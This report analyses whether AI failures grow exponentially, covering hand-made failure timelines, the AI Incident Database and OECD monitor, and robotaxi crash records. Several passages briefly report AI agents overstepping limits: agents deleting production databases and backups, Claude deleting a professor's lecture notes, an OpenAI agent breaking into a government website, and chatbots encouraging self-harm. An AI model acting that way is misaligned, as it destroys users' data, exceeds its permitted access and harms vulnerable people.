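High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and then began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more. This raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. The futures fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes, until an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. The fund's program finished its sale in about 20 minutes. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using manual trading and programs that also took account of price and time.

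Daly's *The Telltale Trade* calls the fund's program "unsophisticated", and its single-input rule is hard to describe as complex AI. The trading firms' software was more elaborate, but the regulators traced the damage to the way the programs interacted in an unsettled market, rather than to an error by any one of them. The entry may also break the rule about deliberate causes. Scott and Yampolskiy classify the crash as partly malicious, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same futures market that day. He pleaded guilty the following year.

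The entry about "a robot for grabbing auto parts" concerns a death at a Volkswagen plant in Baunatal, Germany, in June 2015. The Local's *Assembly robot crushes worker at Volkswagen* (2015) reports that a young man from an outside firm was setting up the robot for a new production line. He was standing inside its working area, which people normally keep out of, when it started, gripped him and pushed him against a metal slab. A Volkswagen spokesman quoted in DW's *Volkswagen* (2015) thought human error was probably to blame, not the robot. The company had an interest in that explanation and offered it within days. Still, neither report describes the robot making a wrong decision.

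This was not the first such death either. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker explain why they leave out ordinary accidents with industrial robots, and in a footnote they cite Kenji Urada, a Japanese worker whom a factory robot killed in 1981. Scott and Yampolskiy cite another death from 1984. If these deaths count as AI failures, the entry belongs in 1981 at the latest; otherwise it should not be on the list.

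The third case comes from Elite Dangerous, a multiplayer space game by Frontier Developments. After an update in 2016, computer-controlled ships began destroying players with weapons that nobody had put in the game. The timeline describes this as game characters that "designed unauthorized superweapons". In its *NPC AI update*, Frontier blamed "some form of networking issue" and joked that the AI had not become sentient.

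Mark Allen, the programmer who fixed the fault, explained it in a thread on the company's forum, *2.1 Discussion on AI weapon spam "rate of fire" bug*. Each weapon has a block of 40 to 50 values, such as range and rate of fire, and the software stores the block's memory address, called a pointer. When control of a computer-run ship passed from one player's machine to another's, the pointer could end up at a different weapon's block. A railgun might then follow the 12-shot firing pattern of a "slugshot" and fire 12 railgun shots. The software's checks missed the error because the pointer always led to valid weapon data. Players' ships never had the fault, since control of them never changes machines.

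The superweapons resulted from a memory error, not from anything the characters had designed. The Mind Matters article keeps them on its list, although it expressly excludes "bugs in code".

In the lost game of Go, by contrast, intelligence was certainly at work, but it is debatable whether anything failed. In March 2016 Google's AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, losing only the fourth. Demis Hassabis, the head of the laboratory that built it, wrote that the program made its mistake on move 79 but kept rating its position as good until about move 87. That is a real error, and TechRepublic's *Top 10 AI failures of 2016* (2016) quotes an expert who suspected a weakness in the way AlphaGo searched through possible moves. If its task was to play at champion level, though, four wins out of five is success. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue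 had also lost a game to Garry Kasparov in 1997 on the way to winning their match.

Correcting the list would barely change the curve. Without the flash crash, the Volkswagen robot and the superweapons, thirteen entries remain, and their cumulative total rises from 4 in 2011 to 13 in 2016, still doubling about every three years. Missing early failures affect the curve's shape much more than incorrect recent entries do.

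### The tank that may never have been photographed

The tank story, the 2016 paper's example of a learning failure, is not on the timeline. In the usual telling, the US Army trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot tanks in photographs. It did very well, but someone then noticed that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead.

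Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, collected versions of the story in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found none with an original source. The oldest full versions date from 1992 and differ from one another. In some, the network has to tell American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood copies. It may instead learn the weather, the angle of the shadows or how the film was developed. Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Detecting Tanks* adds that even the earliest tellers called the story a legend, and that nobody from such a project has ever come forward.

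The tank story most likely began with a remark from the audience at a talk. In an email reproduced in the LessWrong post *machine learning and unintended consequences*, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote that the story came from him. About half a century earlier, he had attended a talk in Los Angeles on a network trained to detect tanks, and afterwards he suggested that it had only learned to tell sunny pictures from cloudy ones. A 1964 paper by Kanal and Randall may describe this research. Branwen concludes that Kanal and Randall assembled their training pictures properly, so the fault Fredkin suspected could not have occurred.

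This is still a reconstruction from one man's memory and an old paper, but it accounts for the missing source. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom the Mind Matters article cites for the story, had warned that it "might or might not be fact". The 2016 paper retells the story without this warning and calls it "a frequently cited example".

Branwen found that the same thing had happened to a newer case. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad program that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to test whether people could detect the flaw from an explanation of its decisions. A year later an article presented the flaw as an accident.

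### Why recent, vivid and English-language cases dominate

A timeline can show exponential growth just because older failures have been forgotten. Suppose AI systems fail equally often every year, but the chance that a compiler finds a given failure halves every three years after it happens. A list made in 2016 would then have half as many entries for 2013 as for 2016, and a quarter as many for 2010, so failures would appear to double every three years. Someone who repeated the search in 2026 would find the same curve, shifted by ten years.

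The lists probably leave out some older failures because people forgot them. Fifteen of the sixteen entries on the first list cite a web page, and the web has far more about 2016 than about 1986. Scott and Yampolskiy, writing in 2019, note that nearly all their own examples come from 2016 to 2019. Forgetting would produce that pattern, but they may also have chosen to start where the earlier list stopped. To distinguish forgetting from growth, researchers would need to search one consistent source equally thoroughly for every year. The RISKS Digest, a running collection of reports on computer failures that Peter Neumann started in 1985, might work, though it would miss failures that its contributors did not think worth submitting.

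The choice of cases also favours good stories, such as a robot grabbing a man or game characters inventing superweapons. The timeline has no entries for everyday errors, such as blocked emails and wrong directions from satellite navigation, though these must vastly outnumber the cases it lists. The superweapons story was also exaggerated. Game Developer's *Frontier inadvertently drives Elite* had reported that the company's efforts led the game's AI "to develop superweapons", but the same article also quoted the networking explanation.

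All sixteen sources are in English. A failure reported in another language reaches such a list only if the English-language press also covers it, as it did the death in Baunatal. A Korean or Brazilian compiler would presumably produce a different list, and perhaps a different curve, since companies introduced AI products at different times in different countries.

Compilers also take cases from one another. TechRepublic drew its ten failures partly from Yampolskiy's list and included all six of his entries for 2016, among them the superweapons. The AI Incident Database lists the TechRepublic article as a report on an incident it calls "Game AI System Produces Imbalanced Game". A reader who finds the superweapons in all three places may take the repetition as confirmation, although none of the compilers found Allen's explanation.

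Copying also undermines a standard method for estimating how many failures the lists miss. Ecologists estimate an animal population by catching animals twice in the same area, multiplying the sizes of the two catches, and dividing by the number of animals caught both times. The method works for lists of failures if the compilers searched independently. Yampolskiy listed six failures for 2016 and TechRepublic listed ten, with six appearing on both lists. The formula gives 6 × 10 / 6 = 10 notable failures worldwide that year, all of them found by TechRepublic. This estimate is absurd because TechRepublic's list borrowed from Yampolskiy's.

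### What the lists are good for

None of this matters much if the purpose is to warn people, because one well-documented case is enough for that. For that purpose, the first-occurrence rule is an advantage, since sixteen different failures are more useful to a designer reviewing possible dangers than sixteen abusive chatbots. Anyone planning after 2016 to let a chatbot post freely on a social network could have learned what to test for from one line about Tay. The Foresight article presents its list as a first public data set of AI failures for safety researchers, who had been offered little else.

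The 2016 paper also makes predictions based on its list. Some were specific enough to be useful, such as that software for screening job applicants would be systematically biased. Two years later, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting program because it marked down women's applications, a case that Scott and Yampolskiy include. Other predictions, such as that joke-writing software would sometimes fail to be funny, were almost certain to come true.

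However, a warning must describe the right mechanism. A game studio that believed the superweapons story might try to restrain its characters' AI, but the useful lesson was to test what happens to memory pointers when ships move between machines. Branwen advises dropping the tank legend and teaching from real cases of misleading training data.

The Mind Matters list includes a medical program that "classified patients with asthma as lower risk". The program estimated how likely pneumonia patients were to die. Hospitals had given those with asthma more intensive care, so fewer of them died, and the program learned that their death rate was lower but not why. A hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have sent home people who needed that care. The researchers caught the error because one of their models consisted of rules they could read. They then decided against using a more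 accurate neural network, which might have learned the same thing undetected. The list puts this failure under 2015, when Rich Caruana and colleagues published an account of it, but the work dates from the mid-1990s. The failure therefore appears about twenty years too late on the curve, though this doesn't weaken the warning to hospitals.

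## Incident databases built from news reports

Hand-made timelines of AI failures omit repeats and depend on what one compiler found. The incident databases of the 2020s include repeats and are continually updated, so their totals come closer to measuring the growth that Yampolskiy described. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, which is edited by people, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is almost entirely automated. Each lists about three and a half times as many incidents for 2025 as for 2022.

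### From a news story to an incident number

The AI Incident Database began in 2018 as a spreadsheet. Its founder, Sean McGregor, called its contents "incidents" because "accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" leave out intentional harm (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*), so the database now lists deepfake scams alongside car crashes. It opened to the public in November 2020, modelled on the aviation industry's databases (Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson, 2022, *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents*). The hope was that people who could look up past harm would be less likely to repeat it.

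A case enters the database in four steps:

1. Someone submits a report, usually a news article. Anyone may do this.
2. An editor checks whether an AI system was involved and whether it caused or nearly caused harm.
3. The editor decides whether the database already has the incident. If so, the report joins the existing entry. If not, the incident gets a new number.
4. Editors and software classify the incident, for example by the type of harm.

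The third step keeps a famous case from being counted many times. In October 2025 the database held about 5,300 reports on 1,200 incidents, more than four per incident, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software to help editors with this step by searching for existing incidents that resemble a new report.

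The database sometimes records similar failures as separate incidents and sometimes groups them into one. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the entries added between May and July 2026. Delivery robots from two companies crashed into bus shelters in Chicago two days apart, and each crash is a separate incident. Waymo robotaxis drove into closed construction zones in Arizona and California, and these failures are grouped as one incident. The social network Discord wrongly banned more than 8,000 users, which is also one incident. The yearly totals are therefore roughly counts of news stories, and a single story can cover one failure or thousands.

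Manual editing also limits how fast the totals can grow. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026), by the database's founder, describes a tight budget and more than 5,000 hand-annotated reports. His slides list one person, Atherton, as the editing team. From February to July 2026 the database gained 257 incident numbers, about ten a week. If newsworthy incidents occurred much faster than that, the total could not keep up without more editors or more automation.

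### The yearly totals from 2012 to 2025

Most published statements about the growth of AI incidents use the same data series, so they are not independent evidence. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) takes the series from the AI Incident Database. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) takes it from the AI Index.

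| Year | Incidents | Growth on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 to 2021 | Under 100 every year | |
| 2022 | About 100 | |
| 2023 | 149 | Roughly 50% |
| 2024 | 233 | 56% |
| 2025 | 362 | 55% |

The 2022 figure of 104 is an estimate, calculated by working back from 233 in 2024 at the 50% annual growth TIME reports for 2022 to 2024. Stanford HAI writes that the yearly number stayed under 100 until 2022.

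Growth of 56% and then 55% looks like a constant factor, with a doubling time of about 19 months. If the same factor had applied all along, the totals would have been 96 in 2022, 61 in 2021, 39 in 2020 and so on. All the years up to and including 2022 would then add up to about

96 / (1 − 1/1.56) ≈ 267 incidents.

The database holds far more incidents than that from those years. It held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, and subtracting the totals for 2023, 2024 and all of 2025 still leaves about 450. Late additions to 2023 and 2024 would lower this figure slightly, but not to anywhere near 267. The number of incidents must therefore have grown more slowly before 2022 than after it.

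Slower constant growth does not fit either. A factor of 1.4 a year gives about the right number of early incidents, but it predicts 132 for 2022 and 185 for 2023, well above the recorded totals. A single jump after 2022 does not fit because the count kept rising, by 84 in 2024 and by another 129 in 2025.

The totals best fit a pattern of slow growth up to about 2022 and much faster growth since. With the 2022 total set to 100, the best straight line for 2022 to 2025 is off by about 20 in every year, while an exponential curve growing 54% a year is never off by more than 3. Chance alone would move totals of this size by 10 to 19, so the straight line fits poorly but can't be ruled out. There are also only four totals, and one of them is an estimate.

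*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) reports a similar trend in a larger collection of 1,331 incidents involving children, combined from three databases, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. The numbers were low and flat through the mid-2010s, rose sharply from about 2020 and accelerated after 2022. This is weak confirmation because the sources overlap. The rise also started earlier, which suggests that the timing depends on the type of incident.

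Forecasts from these totals need care, because Poisson regression, a common method for modeling counts, usually assumes exponential growth. It treats each year's total as a random number scattered around an expected value, and in the usual version the logarithm of that expected value follows a straight line over time. Fitting the model gives an estimate of the doubling time, but it can't show that growth is exponential, because the model allows no other shape. Continuing the curve for 2022 to 2025 would give about 550 incidents for 2026 and nearly 27,000 for 2035. To record that many in 2035, editors would have to process more than 70 new incidents a day.

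### Late additions and the editors' searches

The yearly totals also keep changing after the year is over. An early count for 2025 found 346 incidents, and the AI Index gave 362 in the spring of 2026. At least 37 of the entries that Atherton lists from May to July 2026 are dated 2025, which brings that year's total to at least 399. At least ten more are dated from 2020 to 2024, including a wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021 after a face-recognition search.

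Some of these additions came from one editor, Atherton, who began reading Kosovo's local press after reports of manipulated videos around its election, and then worked backwards in time. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, and six of those are dated 2025. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a place or period.

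Atherton (2026), in an earlier *AI Incident Roundup*, describes similar searches of news and fact-checking sites across the Balkans. The searches found false medical advertisements that used the faces of well-known Croatians and Bulgarians, most of them from 2024. Such searches make the database more complete and correct some of its bias towards English-language news, but a reader can't tell from the totals alone whether Bulgaria had more incidents in 2024 or an editor searched for them more thoroughly in 2026.

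Backfilling makes even the steady growth of 56% and 55% doubtful. The AI Index's 2024 edition reported 123 incidents for 2023, and the 2025 edition raised this to 149. The 2026 edition still reports 233 for 2024, the same number as the 2025 edition, although editors have since added at least a dozen incidents from that year. The 2023 figure therefore includes a year of late additions that the 2024 figure lacks. The first numbers published for each year are 123, 233 and 362, which show growth slowing from 89% to 55%.

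Some kinds of incident are also recorded sooner than others. Abraham and colleagues found that incidents with self-driving cars were recorded an average of 170 days after they happened. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay was one day. The comparison is rough, because a few very late entries raise an average much more than a median. Still, it suggests that the first total for any year includes too large a share of deepfakes, because accidents are added later.

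Accounts of the database sometimes attribute a dip in 2022, the low point before the recent rise, to data collection rather than a fall in incidents. The earliest source appears to be *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), a post on the database's blog by three students at George Washington University. They analysed news reports, several of which can concern one incident, and wrote that a lower intake in 2022 reflected "a limitation in data collection". They gave no figures for the shortfall and did not explain why it occurred.

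The explanation is plausible, since the students published it with the people who run the database. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog in the review queue that December, but it consisted of submissions that did not meet the criteria for an incident, so it would not explain missing incidents. If editors collected too little in 2022 and nobody has since filled the gap, the change of pace after that year is smaller than it looks.

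Changes in press and public attention can raise or lower the totals. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, notes that reports multiply when AI is in the news, which makes incidents appear to grow along with use. As AI becomes routine, however, each mishap is less likely to make the news. The proposal suggests that this second effect is probably much larger, but it has no direct measurement of it.

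Court filings give some idea of how much the AI Incident Database misses. Damien Charlotin's list of invented citations and similar errors was growing by just under five cases a day in 2026, or about 440 in three months. In the three months to July, the database gained 19 entries for errors in legal documents, official policy papers and journalism combined. Even if all 19 were court cases, that would be about 4% of the number added to Charlotin's list. If the database's editors imported his list, its total could roughly double without any new failures. The database's monthly counts for self-driving cars also hardly follow the crash reports that California requires by law.

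### Malfunction and misuse

Much of the recent growth comes from people using AI to do harm. An analysis of the first 346 incidents for 2025 found that 179 (52%) involved deepfakes. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the database's incidents, also attributes about half of recent reports to systems that generate video, voices or images. In most deepfake scams, the software does what its user asks. The 2016 timeline excluded deliberate causes, so it would have left these cases out.

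Without deepfakes, the number of incidents grew much more slowly. Abraham and colleagues counted 296 deepfake incidents in the database between March 2017 and September 2025, with monthly numbers near zero until the end of 2022. If none of the roughly 100 incidents in 2022 involved a deepfake, the rest grew from 100 to 167 in three years, or 19% a year. If 15 of them did, the rest grew from 85 to 167, or 25% a year. At these rates, incidents without deepfakes double in three to four years, compared with 19 months for the whole database.

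This estimate is rough, and the remaining 167 incidents still include other misuse, such as phishing and fake news articles, along with failures. A late addition like the Maryland arrest would also have counted if it had happened in 2025, because the software returned a false match and the police treated it as proof. Even so, a list that kept to the 2016 rules would have grown much more slowly than the series people usually cite as evidence of exponential growth.

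The MIT tracker's trends support the same conclusion. The share of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021, while the share that people caused intentionally has risen every year. However, the number of incidents of one kind can rise even as their share falls. For example, if capability failures fell from 40% of 100 incidents to 20% of 362, their number would rise from 40 to 72.

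Deepfake incidents themselves may have increased in a step rather than along a curve. Abraham and colleagues tried to allow for the spread of deepfake software and public attention to it. They had no count of users, so they added up the "stars" given to eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub, with each star losing half its weight after two years. They measured attention by Google searches for "deepfake". They then looked for sudden changes in whatever these two factors did not explain.

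They found that incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for 43 months, with almost no further rise. The result held when they varied the weights and other settings. They link the change to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both appeared on GitHub only in 2023, after the change. GitHub stars also measure interest among programmers better than use by fraudsters. Still, the finding shows that a steep rise in the raw count can become nearly flat after a correction for exposure and publicity, though this correction is crude.

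McGregor now sorts AI incidents into three groups: accidents and malfunctions, attacks on AI systems, and misuse. He expects misuse to become practically unlimited, since people can misuse AI for almost anything. Companies need records of accidents to improve their products, but they have a reason not to share those records, because plaintiffs can use them in court. Scam victims and fact-checkers don't have this reason to stay silent. The database may therefore capture a smaller share of malfunctions than of misuse, and nobody knows whether that gap has widened.

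Atherton's lists include many kinds of incident. Of the 109 entries from February to April 2026, 54 fall into four groups that consist mainly of misuse: scams, political manipulation, sexual images and cyberattacks. Seven concern AI agents and other workflow software that went wrong during ordinary work. In one, which resembles the Replit case, a Claude Code agent deleted an educational website's production database and its backups. In another, an agent working on a test version of a company's software deleted the live database. These repeats are evidence that agents keep failing in the same way, but seven cases from three months of editing aren't enough to estimate a growth rate.

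### What the databases show about severity

In 2019 Scott and Yampolskiy described the severity of failures as growing exponentially too. The AI Incident Database's yearly totals do not rank incidents by severity, but MIT's tracker adds severity ratings and also sorts incidents by the risk levels of the European Union's AI Act. The highest level, "unacceptable", covers uses that the law prohibits. The share of incidents at that level has risen every year since 2022 and reached 4% in 2025, which would be about 14 of 362 incidents.

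This is too little to establish a growth curve. A legal risk level also doesn't measure harm, because a permitted system, such as driver assistance, can kill people and a prohibited one may injure no one. The tracker rates the harm from each incident separately, but the MIT AI Risk Repository cautions that a language model produces the classifications from raw reports, and that the quality of those reports matters. An early newspaper story may contain only an allegation of harm, as with the lawsuits over suicides, and a rating based on that story records the alleged harm as if it were established.

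The number of people harmed is even harder to infer from an incident count. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching incidents in 2024 and twelve in 2025. A language model estimated that the 2024 incidents involved two harmful conversations and the 2025 incidents involved between 10,014 and 110,025.

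Nearly all of that increase came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about an assessment of harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. Six of the twelve entries described individual people. Counting incidents in these records gives a sixfold rise, while adding up estimated harm gives a rise of at least five thousandfold. Both figures depend more on what a company or researcher chose to publish in 2025 than on how chatbots changed.

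### The OECD's automatic monitor

The OECD avoids the limits of manual editing by having software read the news. Its monitor takes articles from Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 a day in many languages and groups those about the same event. The OECD describes the following steps:

1. The software retrieves events that Event Registry has tagged with AI-related topics, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars. There are about 1,000 a day.
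2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and removes those that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way. If most of them disagree with the event's label, the software changes it.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country and type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
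5. The software compares the summary with existing entries and finds the ten most similar. The model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

This procedure dates from November 2024. Before that, older machine-learning software selected the entries. The OECD is reclassifying the earlier entries by the new method. Until it finishes, comparing 2022 with 2025 partly means comparing two classifiers. The new software may recognise incidents that the old software missed, or reject items that the old software accepted, and readers cannot tell from the yearly totals alone which effect is larger.

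The monitor's monthly average rose from 92 incidents in 2022 to 324 in 2025, a factor of 3.5 in three years. That is a doubling time of about 20 months, close to the AI Incident Database's 19. Stanford HAI reports a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026. One collection relies on editors and the other on software, but both draw on news reports from around the world, so a surge in journalists' interest in AI would raise both counts.

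The full database, which also contains hazards, has continued to grow. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards around 10 November 2026 and about 19,565 in early December, an increase of nearly 30 a day. The OECD's description of its method gives two daily figures, "around 10" and 30. The figure of 30 matches the recent pace, while "around 10" is closer to the pace of 2025.

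Many of these entries are unlike anything Yampolskiy would have listed. Entries from November 2026 include Norway's limits on new data centres, Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese network parts, and a forecast that Germany will lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, all of which the software labels as hazards. It labels Qantas's decision to cut 850 jobs as an incident because the airline linked the cuts partly to AI. A case in which Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes during a routine edit is much closer to a failure, though he later recovered the files. A rise in such a mixed count could come from public debate about jobs and electricity as easily as from unreliable software.

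The monitor can also count a single failure several times, such as when a family sues, when a court rules and when a government responds. The software adds articles to an event for up to four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event. On 10 November 2026 the monitor added an entry on Australia's plan for an AI regulator, which the government announced after an OpenAI agent had broken into a health department website in June. The software classified the announcement as an incident because of the earlier break-in.

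Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's entries for American cases of chatbots and self-harm, and found eight matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. Most were reports about actual self-harm, the resulting lawsuits, or chatbots' general tendency to give bad answers. After removing the general stories and the duplicates, they had one case for 2024 and three for 2025. The raw matches grew almost tenfold while the separate cases grew threefold, and one and three cases are too few to establish a growth rate.

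### Incidents as a share of AI news

The monitor starts from all AI-related events in the news, so the OECD can calculate what share of them are incidents or hazards. In a January 2026 talk, OECD researchers described this share as stable while the number of incidents rose. According to the monitor's home page, incidents have even "gone down as a share of all AI news". If AI news as a whole has grown as fast as incident reports, extra coverage could account for the entire increase in reported incidents.

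Dividing by all AI news corrects for some distortions. If Event Registry adds newspapers or an editor hires another AI reporter, stories about AI products and stories about AI failures should both increase, and the share should stay about the same. A steady share is therefore good evidence against journalists having become more interested in AI's failures than in its other news.

A constant share of incidents in AI news is not evidence that failures have stopped growing. In a hypothetical example, AI news doubles from 10,000 events to 20,000 and incidents double from 300 to 600, so the share is 3% in both years. Incidents could have doubled because twice as many failures occurred, causing twice as much harm, or because newspapers reported twice as large a fraction of the same number of failures.

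The share also falls when other AI news grows faster than incidents do. Stock prices, data centres, elections and new products have given journalists more to write about since 2022. If AI news tripled while incidents doubled, the share would fall by a third. News coverage also does not measure how much people use AI. A large stock-market flotation produces far more news than a billion people asking chatbots for recipes.

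Shares for separate topics have the same weakness. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides the monitor's reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes' shares of the coverage have grown, some have shrunk, and others have fluctuated. Because the shares must add up to 100%, a surge in stories about synthetic media reduces the share of every other theme, even if those problems are as common as before.

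A better denominator would be the amount of use. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate it for chatbots and self-harm. They combined OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots, and got about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's tests of successive models, they estimated that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

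By this estimate, the number of harmful conversations rose by a factor of 1.7 while use tripled, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to 33%. The calculation assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's and that users of all ages are alike, which is doubtful for the companion chatbots popular with teenagers. After allowing for errors in the inputs, Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use rose while harm per conversation fell at only 59%. They put the probability that harm per conversation rose at 10%, and in the remaining 32% of their simulations the changes were too small to classify.

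## Reports required by law and failure rates per mile or operation

Reports required by law should capture a larger and steadier share of failures than news-based databases do, because they do not depend on a journalist's interest. Where someone also publishes the miles driven or operations performed, dividing the number of reported failures by that figure gives an approximate failure rate.

Driverless cars have the best records of this kind, but the records count crashes rather than AI failures. They include a robotaxi that another driver hits from behind at a red light, and usually omit one that blocks a fire engine without touching anything.

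### What companies must report

Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required makers and operators of automated vehicles to report crashes. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers crashes in which the automated system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash. Early versions of the order covered almost any physical contact with a driverless vehicle. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 set a minimum amount of property damage for reporting less severe crashes. Companies must now report the worst crashes within five days and the others monthly.

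The duty to report is narrower for driver assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, and the reports are less complete. Private owners drive most of these cars, so the manufacturer may never learn of a crash. NHTSA warns that a company whose cars transmit more data may report more crashes for that reason alone. Operators of driverless fleets know about nearly every contact because every car has sensors, but their reports can still be incomplete. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. NHTSA later reached a consent order with Cruise over its failure to report the crash fully.

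The number of reports is also a poor count of crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found only 977 separate incidents in 1,692 records, because companies had filed updates and sometimes two companies had to report the same crash. It then excluded incidents off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that were not crashes, such as running over debris, which left 736.

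| Year | Crashes of driverless and test vehicles | Growth on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 (from July) | 38 | |
| 2022 | 112 | |
| 2023 | 224 | 100% |
| 2024 | 362 | 62% |

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used the same federal files, extended to August 2026. By Jang's rules, there were 828 crashes up to the end of 2024, 12% more than Teoh and colleagues found, and 1,622 in the next 20 months. The monthly average rose from about 20 to 81. The higher damage threshold for reporting, introduced in June 2025, should have lowered the count, so the true rise was probably steeper.

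The amendment makes any growth rate for a period that includes June 2025 unreliable. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the new version drops some reports and does little about underreporting by companies. NHTSA has since applied to continue collecting the reports for three more years, according to its *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*.

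California has a longer record. Companies testing autonomous vehicles there have had to report, within ten days, every collision that caused damage, injury or death, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had received 915 reports by 9 January 2026. *Collision patterns and reporting blind spots* examined 970 reports, dated from October 2014 to March 2026, and found that they describe the rough outline of a crash much better than the sequence of movements that led to it. In 27% of them, another vehicle rear-ended a stopped autonomous vehicle.

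Such records can produce a false rate when a running total is mistaken for an annual count. SCVNews wrote that the California DMV received 789 collision reports in the year to November 2024, but that must be the running total since 2014, because the total had reached only 915 a year later. Test vehicles covered 4,498,066 miles in the year to November 2024, according to the DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), so using 789 as the annual count would give 175 collisions per million miles. Over the following year or so, the total rose by 126 reports. Test vehicles drove more than 9 million miles in roughly the same period (California DMV, 2026), so the rate was about 14 per million miles.

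### Crashes per million miles

NHTSA does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its mileage voluntarily, which makes it possible to calculate its crash rate per mile over several years. The first two rows below come from Teoh and colleagues and include only crashes serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police. The last two rows use figures Waymo published at different times and include only crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle.

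| Waymo cars with no human driver | Crashes | Million miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, police-reportable | 16 | 9.12 | 1.75 |
| 2024, police-reportable | 47 | 39.99 | 1.18 |
| First 71.1 million miles, airbag opened | 34 | 71.1 | 0.48 |
| Next 200.2 million miles, airbag opened | 45 | 200.2 | 0.22 |

Police-reportable crashes nearly tripled, from 16 in 2023 to 47 the next year, while the crash rate fell by a third. The drop in the rate may be due to chance. If the rate had been the same in both years, 2023 would have had about 12 of the 63 crashes on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so the actual count of 16 is not unusual.

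The airbag figures are stronger evidence of improvement. At a constant rate, about 21 of the 79 crashes would have happened in the first 71.1 million miles, but 34 did, which is more than three standard deviations higher. Better driving is the obvious explanation, but Waymo also entered new areas during this time and sometimes changes its methods of analysis.

Waymo's driverless mileage grew 4.4-fold in 2024, to 40 million, and then about threefold in 2025, to roughly 121 million. In the first half of 2026 Waymo added between 92 and 101 million miles, depending on whether its December 2025 total already included Atlanta. Mileage has therefore not grown by a constant factor. If the crash rate per mile had stayed steady, crashes would have shown the same fast but slowing growth.

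### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo's own researchers wrote the latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They divided crashes into eleven types and compared Waymo's crash rates with human rates calculated from police reports and state mileage data. The largest reduction relative to human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo now applies the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026.

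| Outcome, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo adjusts the human figures in two ways. It raises the human injury rate because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busy and dangerous. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they have a large effect. Teoh and colleagues made neither, and their human injury rate for whole urban areas is about 1.5 per million miles instead of 3.77. Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 55% lower than that.

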